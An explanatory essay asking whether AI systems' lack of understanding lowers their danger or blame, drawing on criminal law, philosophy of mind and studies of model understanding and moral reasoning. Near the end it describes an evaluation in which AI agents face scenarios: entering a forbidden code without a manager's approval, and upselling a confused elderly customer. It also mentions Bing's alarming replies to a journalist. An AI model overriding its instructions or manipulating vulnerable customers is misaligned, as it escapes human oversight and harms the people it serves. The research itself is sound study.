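# Does Lacking Understanding Make an AI System Less Dangerous or Less Blameworthy?

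## What do "understanding", "danger" and "blame" mean here?

People often say that an artificial intelligence (AI) system does not really understand what it is doing. Some conclude that such a system cannot be very dangerous. Others conclude that it is not at fault for the harm it causes, and that if no person meant the harm either, perhaps nobody is at fault. The conclusions about danger and blame need different arguments, and a person can accept one and reject the other.

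In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV wrote in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (a formal letter of teaching) that AI systems "do not understand what they produce", have no moral conscience and do not bear responsibility for consequences. The passage is quoted in National Herald's *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*. He did not conclude from this that they are harmless. Esparza (2026), in *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ on AI*, summarizes the letter as saying that AI cannot bear moral responsibility but can exclude people, manipulate them and concentrate power.

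An opinion piece in China Daily (2026) does conclude that the risk is lower, arguing that people who expect catastrophe from AI have lost sight of how chatbots work. On its account, a chatbot's output reflects which words tend to follow which in an enormous amount of text, so when Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave the journalist Kevin Roose alarming answers, it was producing the sort of sentence that fills romance novels. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues instead that slogans such as "just autocomplete" and "stochastic parrots" lead people to underrate the risks that come from unreliability, misuse and scale.

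### Language models and AI agents

Most of this discussion is about large language models. A language model is a computer program that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes how probable each possible next token is. Developers train it on a vast body of text by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. They then train it further on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies. To write a reply, software uses the model's probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

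An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other systems with little human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples of what agents do. Many agents are built around a language model. Lin explains that the surrounding software treats some of the model's output as commands, for instance to query a database, and puts the results into the next prompt. Each step is still next-token prediction, but the whole loop can direct a course of action. These additions can greatly improve performance. GeneGPT, which connected an existing model to public genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

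### Four senses of "understanding"

Functional understanding means tracking how things work well enough to predict, explain and adapt, whether or not anything is experienced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) has the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never met before and can foresee what a change in one part will do to the others. The philosopher Stephen Grimm compares this kind of grasp to a map of what depends on what, on which one can alter a value at one point and work out what changes elsewhere. (Some philosophers reply that ordinary knowledge already takes abilities of this kind, so that understanding is nothing special. That is a dispute about how to classify the mechanic's ability, and nobody in it doubts that she has it.)

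People can easily lack functional understanding without noticing. Most adults know what the word "bicycle" means and feel that they understand how the pedals drive one, but the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often get it badly wrong when they try to explain it. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, argues more generally that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

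A second sense of understanding is knowing what words mean, or what they are about. In 2015 the New Zealander Nigel Richards won the French-language world Scrabble championship although he did not speak French. He had a superb functional understanding of the game, in that he knew which strings of letters the rules allow and where on the board they would score, but he presumably could not have told his opponents what most of them meant.

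A system can also grasp meaning more or less deeply. According to *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025), a paper on language and the brain, the brain's language system builds only a shallow representation of what a sentence means, and must pass information to other parts of the brain for deeper understanding. The paper's clearest example of a system with only the shallow kind is GPT-2, an early language model with a remarkable command of linguistic patterns but much less ability to do anything with language. Critics of AI often mean the deeper kind. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, the American privacy group EPIC describes AI tools as incapable of understanding the meaning of their own outputs. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* doubts that a language model understands what it says, because nothing in the process checks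 whether the text is true.

Moral understanding means grasping why an act is wrong and being able to act for that reason. A dog that waits for the kitchen to empty before it takes the roast off the table has a fair functional understanding of its owners' habits, but no idea why taking other people's food might be wrong. People can also hold a correct moral belief without fully understanding it. The philosopher Alison Hills gives the example of believing that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. Someone could accept this on a friend's word and still have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. Someone who understands it can reason from it, for example about whether the same duty covers a stranger abroad. Hills thinks this ability is hard or impossible to pass on just by telling someone, but other philosophers disagree.

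The last sense is conscious experience. A newborn baby feels hunger and pain, though it knows no words and can predict very little. A satellite navigation unit has a limited functional understanding, since it predicts the arrival time and finds another route when a road closes, but hardly anyone thinks it feels anything.

The Pope used several of these senses together when he wrote that AI systems do not feel joy or pain, do not judge good and evil and do not understand their products. Lin divides understanding more coarsely, into functional understanding and a "human-like, embodied, experiential" kind, and says current models have a good deal of the first and none of the second. Other researchers dispute both claims. Whoever is right, evidence that a system lacks understanding in one sense is not in itself evidence that it lacks it in another, and an argument about risk may well depend on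 a different sense from an argument about blame.

### Danger

How dangerous something is depends on how likely it is to do harm and how severe that harm would be. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define risk this way in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten thousand people has the same average death toll as the certain death of ten, but a government might reasonably worry more about the first, since a society may find it harder to recover from one huge loss than from many small ones.

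The same report uses a separate word, "hazard", for an event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Growing a lethal virus in a laboratory is always a hazard, but the risk is far lower behind sealed doors than on an open bench. Similarly, the danger an AI system poses depends on its circumstances as well as its capability, meaning what it can reliably bring about. A very capable system that can reach nothing outside a locked room may pose less risk than a mediocre medical chatbot with a million trusting users.

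This definition of danger does not mention a mind. Understanding, in some sense of the word, might still make a system more or less likely to do harm, and might change how bad the harm would be. Those are factual questions that the definition does not settle.

### Causing, liability and blame

The word "responsible" has several senses. A storm can be responsible for a flood, and so can the engineer who neglected the dam. In the 1960s the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joel Feinberg each tried to list these senses. Gardner (2008) recounts in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* that Feinberg arrived at ten or eleven and Hart at four or five. Both showed that earlier writers had often argued at cross-purposes because they switched between senses. For the question of AI harm, the important distinction is among causing a harm, being liable for it and deserving blame for it.

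*Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a paper on criminal law, gives the example of a visitor who knocks over a valuable Ming vase. She helped cause the breakage but is not to blame if a child rushed past and sent her stumbling into the vase, or if somebody had just put it behind a door that she then opened. On the usual analysis, blame requires that the person had control over what happened and knew, or could fairly have been expected to know, what her conduct might bring about.

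Liability means being legally answerable for a harm, by punishment or payment, whether or not one deserves blame. The same paper cites a British offence of causing polluting matter to enter controlled waters, which a person commits even if she did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that she was polluting the water. The author thinks such convictions are unjust, but the person convicted is still liable. Blame can also exist without criminal liability. A visitor who breaks the vase through plain carelessness deserves some blame, but she has not committed the English offence of criminal damage, which requires at least recklessness. A civil court might still make her pay for the vase. Criminal lawyers call the forbidden conduct and its results the *actus reus* and the required state of mind the *mens rea*.

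Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, observed that advanced legal systems make punishment for serious crimes depend on mental conditions. He noted that these are easiest to state as a list of excuses, such as that the person was unconscious or was mistaken about what her movements would cause. The excuses reflect the view that a responsible agent must be able to understand the considerations that bear on her action and to direct her own behaviour. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces this view through Hart back to Aristotle.

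Gardner starts from a different ability, that of giving an intelligible account of one's reasons, and calls it basic responsibility. For example, a driver who has run into a parked car owes its owner an account of what happened. She may offer a justification (she swerved to miss a small boy) or an excuse (she panicked, with good reason). Even a feeble account shows basic responsibility, as long as it is intelligible.

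A human being can lack basic responsibility in a particular case or altogether. Someone knocked into a bystander by a blow has no reasons to give for the collision. She "might as well have been a fridge", in Gardner's phrase, though she can answer for nearly everything else she does that day. Babies and small toddlers cannot yet answer for anything. Feinberg similarly held that dogs and infants can kill, perhaps even deliberately, but cannot murder. Saying of an AI system that "it did not understand what it was doing" could likewise mean that it lacked some piece of information on the occasion, just as the visitor did not know about the vase behind the door, or that it is not the kind of thing that can answer for its conduct at all.

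### Four combinations

Danger and blame vary separately, so there are four ways to combine them.

| | Deserves blame | Does not deserve blame |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | A murderer | A virus |
| **Not dangerous** | A failed poisoner | A pebble |

A murderer is both dangerous and blameworthy, and a pebble is neither. A virus may kill millions, and doctors isolate the people who carry it without blaming the virus. A man who means to poison his neighbour might reach for the wrong jar and stir sugar into her tea. She would be unharmed, but most people would still blame him severely for what he intended and tried to do.

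He belongs in the bottom row only if the table is about the act. The cup of tea was harmless, but the man may find the right jar next week, and anyone deciding whether to leave him alone with the neighbour should count him as dangerous. We need to make the same distinction with a machine, between how much harm a single output was likely to do and how much the system is likely to do over years of use.

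Liability has no column of its own because people in either column can be liable. The law may punish the faultless polluter as well as the murderer, though only the murderer deserves it. Putting something in the right-hand column also doesn't clear everyone connected with it. Nobody blames a virus, but a laboratory that carelessly let one escape might deserve a great deal of blame.

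## How does criminal law separate a harmful act from a guilty mind?

To convict someone of a serious crime, a prosecutor ordinarily has to prove that the defendant did what the law forbids (the *actus reus*) and did it with the state of mind the offence requires (the *mens rea*). The usual reason, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, is that criminal punishment can be severe, so societies mostly keep it for deliberate wrongdoing rather than accidental harm. Lawyers developed these rules for human beings, and the guide notes that nobody yet knows how courts will apply them to harm done by AI.

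### The forbidden act

The *actus reus* can include circumstances as well as conduct and its results. For homicide, the conduct can be almost anything, but the victim must be a living human being (a circumstance) and must die because of what the defendant did (a result). A man who shoots a corpse, mistaking it for his sleeping enemy, has not committed homicide.

The conduct must also include a voluntary act. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) gives an influential statement of this rule. The Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed the Code in 1962 as a model statute for legislatures to copy or adapt. The Code does not treat reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep or unconsciousness, or conduct under hypnosis as voluntary. It also excludes any other movement that "is not a product of the effort or determination of the actor". Thoughts alone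 are never enough. A failure to act counts only if the law imposed a duty to act and the person was physically able to do it, as when a parent does not feed her baby although she could.

The requirement that conduct be voluntary is easy to meet. Habitual movements count, such as changing gear while thinking about something else, and only part of the conduct has to be voluntary. A driver who has a seizure is not acting when his foot jams the accelerator, but if he knew he was prone to seizures, a court might convict him for driving at all.

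### Four levels of mens rea

"Guilty mind", the usual translation of *mens rea*, is slightly misleading. The offender does not have to feel guilty, and ignorance of the criminal law is rarely a defence. A son who kills his suffering father out of love, sure that he is doing right, has the *mens rea* for murder because he meant to kill. Under the Code, *mens rea* depends on what a person was aiming at and what he realised, or should have realised, about his conduct. This is much closer to functional than to moral understanding.

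Section 2.02 of the Code names four levels of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, reviews the law of twenty-five states whose *mens rea* rules show the Code's influence. In New Hampshire, one of those states, the General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* requires one of the four levels for any murder, felony or misdemeanor.

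Suppose that five nurses on five wards each inject a patient with the same fatal dose of morphine.

The first nurse, who stands to inherit her patient's house, gives him an injection to kill him. She acts purposely because his death is her "conscious object", even if she thinks the dose has only a modest chance of working.

The second nurse has a patient who has been shouting all night, and she gives him the dose to quiet him before the inspectors arrive. She does not want him to die, but she knows that a dose this large will kill him. She acts knowingly, because she is aware that his death is practically certain.

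The third nurse suspects that the doctor has written down the wrong dose and that it might kill the patient. Ringing him would take ten minutes and her shift is over, so she gives the injection anyway. She acts recklessly, which the Code defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. (The word "unjustifiable" protects the surgeon who knows that an operation may kill a patient, but also knows that the patient will certainly die without it.)

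The fourth nurse misplaces the decimal point and gives ten times the dose the doctor ordered. She forgets to have a second person check it, as the hospital requires for every dose of morphine, and she doesn't realize anything is wrong. Under the Code, she acts negligently if she should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and her failure to see it was a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would have taken in her situation. An ordinary slip of the kind careful people sometimes make is not enough.

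The fifth nurse takes a vial from the usual shelf, reads the label, and has a colleague check the dose. Somebody has put the label for a weak solution on a vial of a much stronger one, and even a careful nurse would not have noticed.

| What the nurse had in mind | Level | Offence under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the patient dead | Purpose | Murder, a first-degree felony |
| Knew he would die | Knowledge | Murder, a first-degree felony |
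| Ignored a risk she knew about | Recklessness | Manslaughter, a second-degree felony |
| Missed a risk she should have seen | Negligence | Negligent homicide, a third-degree felony |
| Believed a false label | None | None |

Every patient died, and a film of the five injections might show no difference between them. Only what each nurse wanted, realised or ought to have realised separates the murderer from the innocent woman. Juries can't observe this directly, so they usually have to infer it from circumstances such as the inheritance or the suspicious note in the chart.

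The deceived nurse has a defence because her mistake rules out every state of mind that the homicide offences require. If someone switched the labels to kill the patient, he is guilty of murder, even if he was miles away when she gave the injection. The Code holds a person accountable for what an innocent person does if he caused her to do it and had the required *mens rea*.

Purpose and knowledge lead to the same offence in the table, but the difference can matter elsewhere. As Just Security explains, helping with someone else's crime is generally a crime only if the helper wanted it to succeed, and knowing about it is not enough. Under the Code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true also counts as knowing it, unless she actually believes it is false. For example, a nurse who strongly suspects that a vial holds poison cannot protect herself by choosing not to read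 the label.

Recklessness can also amount to murder if it shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life". California's courts considered how aware of the risk a person must be under the state's own version, "implied malice", in the case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. According to Just Security, people had warned her repeatedly about the dogs, they had been out of control or threatening about thirty times, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to control them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The trial judge thought the conviction required her to have known that her conduct was highly likely to kill somebody. The Court of Appeal thought it enough that she had consciously disregarded a risk of serious injury. The state's Supreme Court chose a standard between the two, requiring her to have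 been aware that she was endangering another person's life.

When a statute does not specify a *mens rea*, the Code requires at least recklessness. It allows conviction without any of the four levels of *mens rea* only for minor offences that carry nothing worse than a fine.

### Automatism, infancy and insanity

The deceived nurse lacked one piece of information. The law has separate rules for people who could not control or understand what they were doing.

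Automatism is the defence of someone whose body moved without his control, such as a sleepwalker who pushes his wife down the stairs. Under the test in *4.2 Voluntariness*, part of the Australian Attorney-General's Department's guide to the country's criminal code, the person must have lacked all capacity for choice. A groggy man who could have stopped himself with an effort does not qualify. Automatism does not require a failure of understanding. A woman whose arm jerks in a spasm may be wide awake and see that it is about to hit a child. She cannot plead ignorance, but she still has a defence because, in the law's sense, she has not acted.

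Infancy excuses people because of their age. Under the Code, an ordinary criminal court cannot convict anyone for what he did before he turned sixteen, and his case belongs to a juvenile court. The rule does not test understanding, so a fifteen-year-old who knows exactly what murder is has the same protection as a toddler. The older common-law rule exempted all children under seven, but it did test the understanding of children between seven and fourteen, whom the prosecution could convict by proving that they had known the act was wrong. A ten-year-old who pushed his sister into a canal could be excused even if he knew she would drown, as long as he did not know that pushing her was wrong.

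The classic test of insanity comes from *M'Naghten's Case* (House of Lords, 1843). Daniel M'Naghten had shot Edward Drummond in the back, and Drummond died. Medical witnesses testified that M'Naghten had a delusion that took away his control over his actions and his perception of right and wrong in anything connected with it. The jury acquitted him. The verdict troubled the House of Lords, which asked the country's judges to state the law.

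The judges answered that the law presumes everyone to be sane. To rebut the presumption, the defence must prove that the accused had a defect of reason, caused by a disease of the mind, and that because of it he either did not know "the nature and quality of the act he was doing" or did not know that it was wrong. A woman who presses a pillow over her husband's face in the belief that she is putting out a fire, for example, would not know the nature of her act. By "wrong" the judges meant something he ought not to do, rather than something illegal, since the law treats everyone as knowing the law.

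They added that someone who is deluded about one matter but otherwise sane should be judged as if the delusion were true. If a man kills someone because he falsely believes that person is trying to kill him, he goes unpunished, because self-defence would have excused him had he been right. If he kills because he falsely believes that his victim has ruined his reputation, he is liable to punishment, because nobody may kill for that reason.

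This test excuses some people who have *mens rea*. A mother might drown her child because an illness has convinced her that it is her duty. She knows what drowning is and intends it, so she acts purposely in the Code's sense, but she may be not guilty if she did not know that it was wrong. The required intention is therefore not enough for criminal responsibility, because the person must also have been able to know something about right and wrong.

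The knowledge can be fairly shallow, though. A man who knows that killing is wrong only because everybody has told him so seems to count as sane under the M'Naghten test, even if he does not understand why it is wrong. The Code's own insanity test depends on whether a person lacked "substantial capacity" to *appreciate* that his conduct was criminal (or, in an alternative wording, wrongful). According to the notes that the American Law Institute published with the Code, someone may fail to appreciate this by not grasping the significance of his actions "in some deeper sense", which is closer to moral understanding. The Code also excuses people who could not make themselves obey the law. Some of the evidence suggested that M'Naghten himself could not, but the English judges made no such exception. However, the Code does not accept a long criminal record as the only evidence of mental disease,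 because the most persistent offenders could then use their persistence as an excuse.

### Restraint without blame

An insanity verdict is an acquittal, but the Code still requires the court to commit the person to an institution and to release her only once it is satisfied that her release would not endanger her or other people.

In September 1975, police in Washington, D.C. arrested a man named Jones for trying to steal a jacket from a department store. The maximum sentence was one year. A hospital psychologist reported that Jones had paranoid schizophrenia and that it had led to the attempted theft. The government did not contest his insanity plea, and the court acquitted him and committed him to a mental hospital. Two months later, the court held a hearing and found that he was still ill and dangerous. By February 1977, he had spent more than a year in hospital. He demanded that the court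 either release him or require the government to meet the stricter rules for committing patients who had never faced a criminal charge.

Jones lost by five votes to four in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jones v. United States* (1983). The majority wrote, "As he was not convicted, he may not be punished." His confinement rested on his illness and the danger he posed, so the sentence he might have received was irrelevant. By the same reasoning, a killer acquitted by reason of insanity who recovered quickly could be released within fifty days.

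If Jones had been convicted, the state would have had to release him by a fixed date, because punishment is supposed to bear some relation to the crime. Confinement based on danger has no such limit, so his case does not suggest that removing blame makes the law gentler. The evidence that he was dangerous was also rather thin. The majority held that proof of any criminal act, even a non-violent one, indicates dangerousness, and that a danger to property counts. Jones argued that research did not support predicting future danger from past acts, and the majority replied that legislatures may act before psychiatrists agree. Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought that an insanity verdict alone could not justify holding someone indefinitely, and that the government should have to prove illness and danger by clear and convincing evidence.

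US courts do not let the state hold an acquitted person only because he is dangerous. According to the O'Connor Institute's summary of *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a person acquitted as insane must go free once he is no longer mentally ill, even if he may still be dangerous.

Quarantine doesn't require a crime. In 1907 New York's health authorities confined Mary Mallon, a cook who carried typhoid without falling ill and had infected members of several households she worked for. She did not believe that she carried it. The authorities didn't have to show that she had done wrong or understood the risk, because she could spread the bacteria regardless. They released her in 1910 on her promise to stop cooking, and confined her again in 1915 after she broke the promise and infected people at a maternity hospital. By then the case for blaming her was much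 stronger, but the reason for confining her was still that she could infect others.

### Blame without harm

The nurse with the false label killed a man but committed no crime, and attempts are the reverse case. The failed poisoner who stirred sugar into his neighbour's tea, thinking it was poison, hurt nobody but is guilty of attempted murder. Under the Code, courts judge an attempt by the circumstances as the person believed them to be, so it is no defence that the method could not have worked.

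The Code grades most attempts as severely as the completed crime. Harm still makes some difference, though, because attempted murder is one grade below murder. The failed poisoner's crime therefore has the same grade as that of the nurse who recklessly killed her patient.

To convict someone of attempting a crime she has not finished, the Code requires a "substantial step" that strongly confirms her purpose, such as lying in wait for the victim. This requirement keeps the law from punishing people for wishes alone. The court can also reduce the offence, or in extreme cases dismiss the charge, if the method is so hopeless that neither the conduct nor the person presents a public danger. A man who tries to kill his rival by sticking pins into a doll would probably qualify, even though his intention is as bad as a poisoner's.

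### Can the absence of a thought be a guilty mind?

Negligence is hard to fit into this distinction. The nurse who misplaced the decimal point did not want to kill anyone and was unaware of the risk, so her supposed guilty mind is only a failure to think of it. Legal writers such as Jerome Hall, Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan have objected to criminal liability for negligence. Hart set out to answer the objection that only an actual state of mind, such as intending or foreseeing harm, can justify punishment, which would mean that people convicted of negligence are punished without being at fault.

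In *But What Does that Say About Me?*, Greenberg sets out Hart's reply. Hart began with an everyday exchange in which one person, who has perhaps broken a vase, says he just didn't think, and the other answers, "But you should have thought." Most people find that answer fair. Hart argued that noticing dangers, remembering what one has to do and thinking before acting are abilities, much like lifting an arm. He thought punishment should depend on whether the person had "the normal capacities, physical and mental, for doing what the law requires", and a fair opportunity to use them. A careless person who had both could have taken care, in the same sense that a deliberate wrongdoer could have held back.

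The same reasoning explains when "I didn't think" is a good excuse. Hart's examples are people who have defective memories, who cannot tell a dangerous situation from a harmless one, or on whom repeated instructions and punishments have had no effect. Suppose the nurse who misplaced the decimal point had early, undiagnosed dementia. Her mistake and her patient's death would be the same, but on Hart's view punishing her would be wrong, because she could not have done better.

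"I didn't realise" may be a confession or an excuse, depending on what the speaker was capable of realising. This seems right, and it is a good answer to the charge that negligence is no fault at all. It is less clear that it shows how much blame the negligent person deserves. Greenberg notes that Hart argued only that punishing negligence could be justifiable, and took no position on whether the law should do it.

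Greenberg borrows a further objection from the legal scholar Andrew Simester, that failing to use an ability need not reflect badly on a person. One nurse might forget to have the dose checked because the patient in the next bed has just stopped breathing. Another might forget because she finds her patients tedious and rarely gives them much thought. Both could have remembered, so Hart's test does not distinguish between them, but most of us would blame the second far more. Greenberg concludes that blame requires both the capacity to have done better and a failure that shows ill will or too little concern for other people.

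## Do present AI systems understand what they are doing?

People who conclude that AI poses little risk, or that nobody is to blame for what it does, often start from the premise that AI systems do not understand what they are doing. The best-known argument for that premise predates today's chatbots and concerns whether a computer can know what words mean.

### Knowing what words mean

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but he has a rule book in English. When people pass Chinese writing into the room, he uses the book to look up which characters to send back, identifying them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that the people outside think he is a native speaker. Searle thought it obvious that he would not understand a word of the conversation. He argued that a computer also only handles symbols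 according to rules, so running the right program cannot be enough for understanding.

Critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system. The room as a whole might understand Chinese, just as a brain understands English although none of its cells does. Searle answered that he could memorize the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not know what any character meant. Some critics say that his head would then contain a second mind that understands Chinese but is inaccessible to him. Both the second mind and memorizing that many rules sound far-fetched, and it is not clear how far anyone should trust their intuitions about such a case.

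Searle's Chinese room argument gives no reason to expect that a program will do anything badly. Searle stipulates that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so its reply to a question about a broken engine would help someone fix it. The room has plenty of functional understanding but, if Searle is right, no grasp of meaning. He nevertheless later argued that machines pose no threat of their own.

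Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a claim that is easier to test. They defined the meaning of a sentence as the relation between its words and what the speaker intends to communicate, and argued that a system trained only on the words "has a priori no way to learn meaning". In their illustration, two people stranded on separate islands chat through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, though it has never seen anything they talk about. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk, but when she says a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has nothing useful to send, because it does not know what a bear or a stick is.

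Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. This is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller than it looks, because the octopus had overheard only two people, whereas a chatbot's training text describes a great many bears. Their thesis also covers only systems trained solely on text, so strictly speaking it does not apply to the many models that developers now also train on pictures and on people's ratings of their answers.

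Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability can also look inside a model for something that is about bears or bridges. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) draw on this field in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* to argue that models have several kinds of understanding. At each stage of processing, a model's activity is a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space of many dimensions. Certain directions in that space, called features, correspond to particular things. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet (2024). It became active for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in different languages. It reached its highest levels only for that bridge, so it was not a general feature for bridges or famous landmarks. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal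 maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the reply was "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

The last step shows that the feature drives what the model writes and does not merely accompany it. It is harder to say whether the feature is *about* the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz mention a theory that an internal state represents whatever it has the function of representing, and that functions come from a history of selection, as the heart's function of pumping does. Training selects features because they help the model predict correctly, so on this theory the bridge feature is about the bridge, and activating for a ferry is a mistake. Searle would not have been persuaded. When critics suggested giving his room a camera, he answered that the pictures would reach him as more symbols.

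The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further. In a passage quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), they call ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans, which can know, believe and want things. They start from ordinary descriptions of what ChatGPT does, such as answering questions, and think it a mistake to start from its internal workings. They argue that answering a question requires knowing something, that knowing it requires believing it, and so on for other mental states.

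Each of these steps relies on abilities that go together in people. For example, someone who can explain what a rhyme is can nearly always hear one. If language models can have one such ability without the others, an observer who sees one should be slower to infer the rest.

### Explaining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that can define a concept can also apply it. They argue that a short exam works on people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, which a few well-chosen questions can rule out. For example, a student who wrongly believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

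In the paper's formal version, *f*\* is the correct way of sorting examples of a concept from non-examples, and *F*ₕ is the set of ways in which people actually sort them. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions such that anyone whose way of sorting is in *F*ₕ, and who agrees with *f*\* on those questions, agrees with *f*\* on everything. A machine whose way of sorting lies outside *F*ₕ could answer the keystone questions correctly and still have the concept wrong. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

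"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports a study that asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then asked it to classify examples, write an example to specification, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word did not rhyme.

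| Task | Average failure rate | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples (1 = guessing) | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| Producing an example | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 |

The models got roughly 28 in 100 of the classification questions wrong. The reported figure is twice as high because the researchers scaled the error rate so that pure guessing would score 1.

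They also asked models to judge their own examples in a separate conversation. GPT-4o disagreed with itself about a third of the time. A newer kind of model, o3-mini, works through a problem before answering, and it disagreed with itself only once or twice in a hundred times. But o3-mini did slightly worse than average on another test, in which each model answered questions it had made up and then graded the answers.

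These results are good evidence that a correct definition from a chatbot is a less reliable sign of understanding than the same definition from a student. They are weaker evidence that models lack functional understanding altogether, since the models used the concepts correctly more often than not. The models are also old by now, and the researchers gave no scores for people on the same tasks, only examples of errors that no person who understood the concept would make.

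Other experiments have shown that models can learn how something works. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could still read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a piece had changed colour, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, which would not happen with a table of common move sequences.

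Beckmann and Queloz give another example, known as grokking. A model spends a long time apparently just memorizing its training examples, then abruptly begins to get new ones right. Its internal complexity usually drops when this happens, as if one rule had replaced a long list. In one well-studied case, a model learned a kind of clock arithmetic, in which nine plus five makes two, by turning the numbers into rotations around a circle.

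Beckmann and Queloz think that compact rules exist alongside memorized fragments and crude rules of thumb in the same model, and that which of them produces a given answer depends on the task. This would explain how a model could define a rhyme scheme and then fail to follow it. It also suggests that the question "does it understand?" has no single answer, even for one model.

In mathematics, it is now fairly clear that AI systems understand what they are doing. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian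 conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In December the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of results from AI.

The models could not have copied these answers, because nobody had written them down, and a single false step would have invalidated a proof. If functional understanding means tracking how things work well enough to handle new cases, these systems have it for large parts of mathematics. A follower of Searle can still insist that they do not know what a number is, and mathematical results cannot refute this. But mathematics is unusual in that developers can check a model's answers exactly, and success there does not guarantee a similar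 grasp of how a hospital ward works.

### Moral reasons and moral verdicts

Someone who understands why an act is wrong can identify the facts that make it wrong and act on them. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar similarly distinguishes recognizing and understanding reasons from being disposed to act on them. There is much better evidence that present AI systems recognize such reasons than that they are disposed to act on them.

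Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked six models and a group of ordinary people to analyse twelve moral stories from earlier research, and had 590 other people compare the answers in pairs. The models did as well as the people or better at everything, from spotting what mattered to drawing a conclusion. But the published stories had already left out nearly everything irrelevant. When the researchers wrote twelve new ones with the clutter left in, three of the six models did significantly worse than ordinary people at picking out the morally important facts. (Professional philosophers did no better than anyone else.)

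Newer models seem to have mostly overcome this. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a test of eight models on a thousand generated cases, to which the researchers added irrelevant details and unrelated chat histories. The distractions often changed how many morally relevant features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. Lazar, who worked on both projects, admits that the newer test may be too easy, although one very small model failed it.

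Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, took dilemmas for which philosophers had listed what a good analysis should cover, and asked models to write their own lists. The lists from three leading models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points. Those from four much smaller and older models captured 81.2% to 86.2%, so listing considerations may not be a very demanding skill. Zhu and Lazar say their results do not settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

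Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, looked at choices instead. They put nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the position of an AI agent that must either take a single action or leave it. There were three scenarios:

- A chemical plant has a leak. An engineer asks the agent to enter a code that would stop it, but the agent's instructions forbid this without a manager's approval.
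- A confused elderly customer, who has already turned down an upgrade because of her budget, contacts technical support. The agent has instructions to recommend upgrades that suit a customer's needs.
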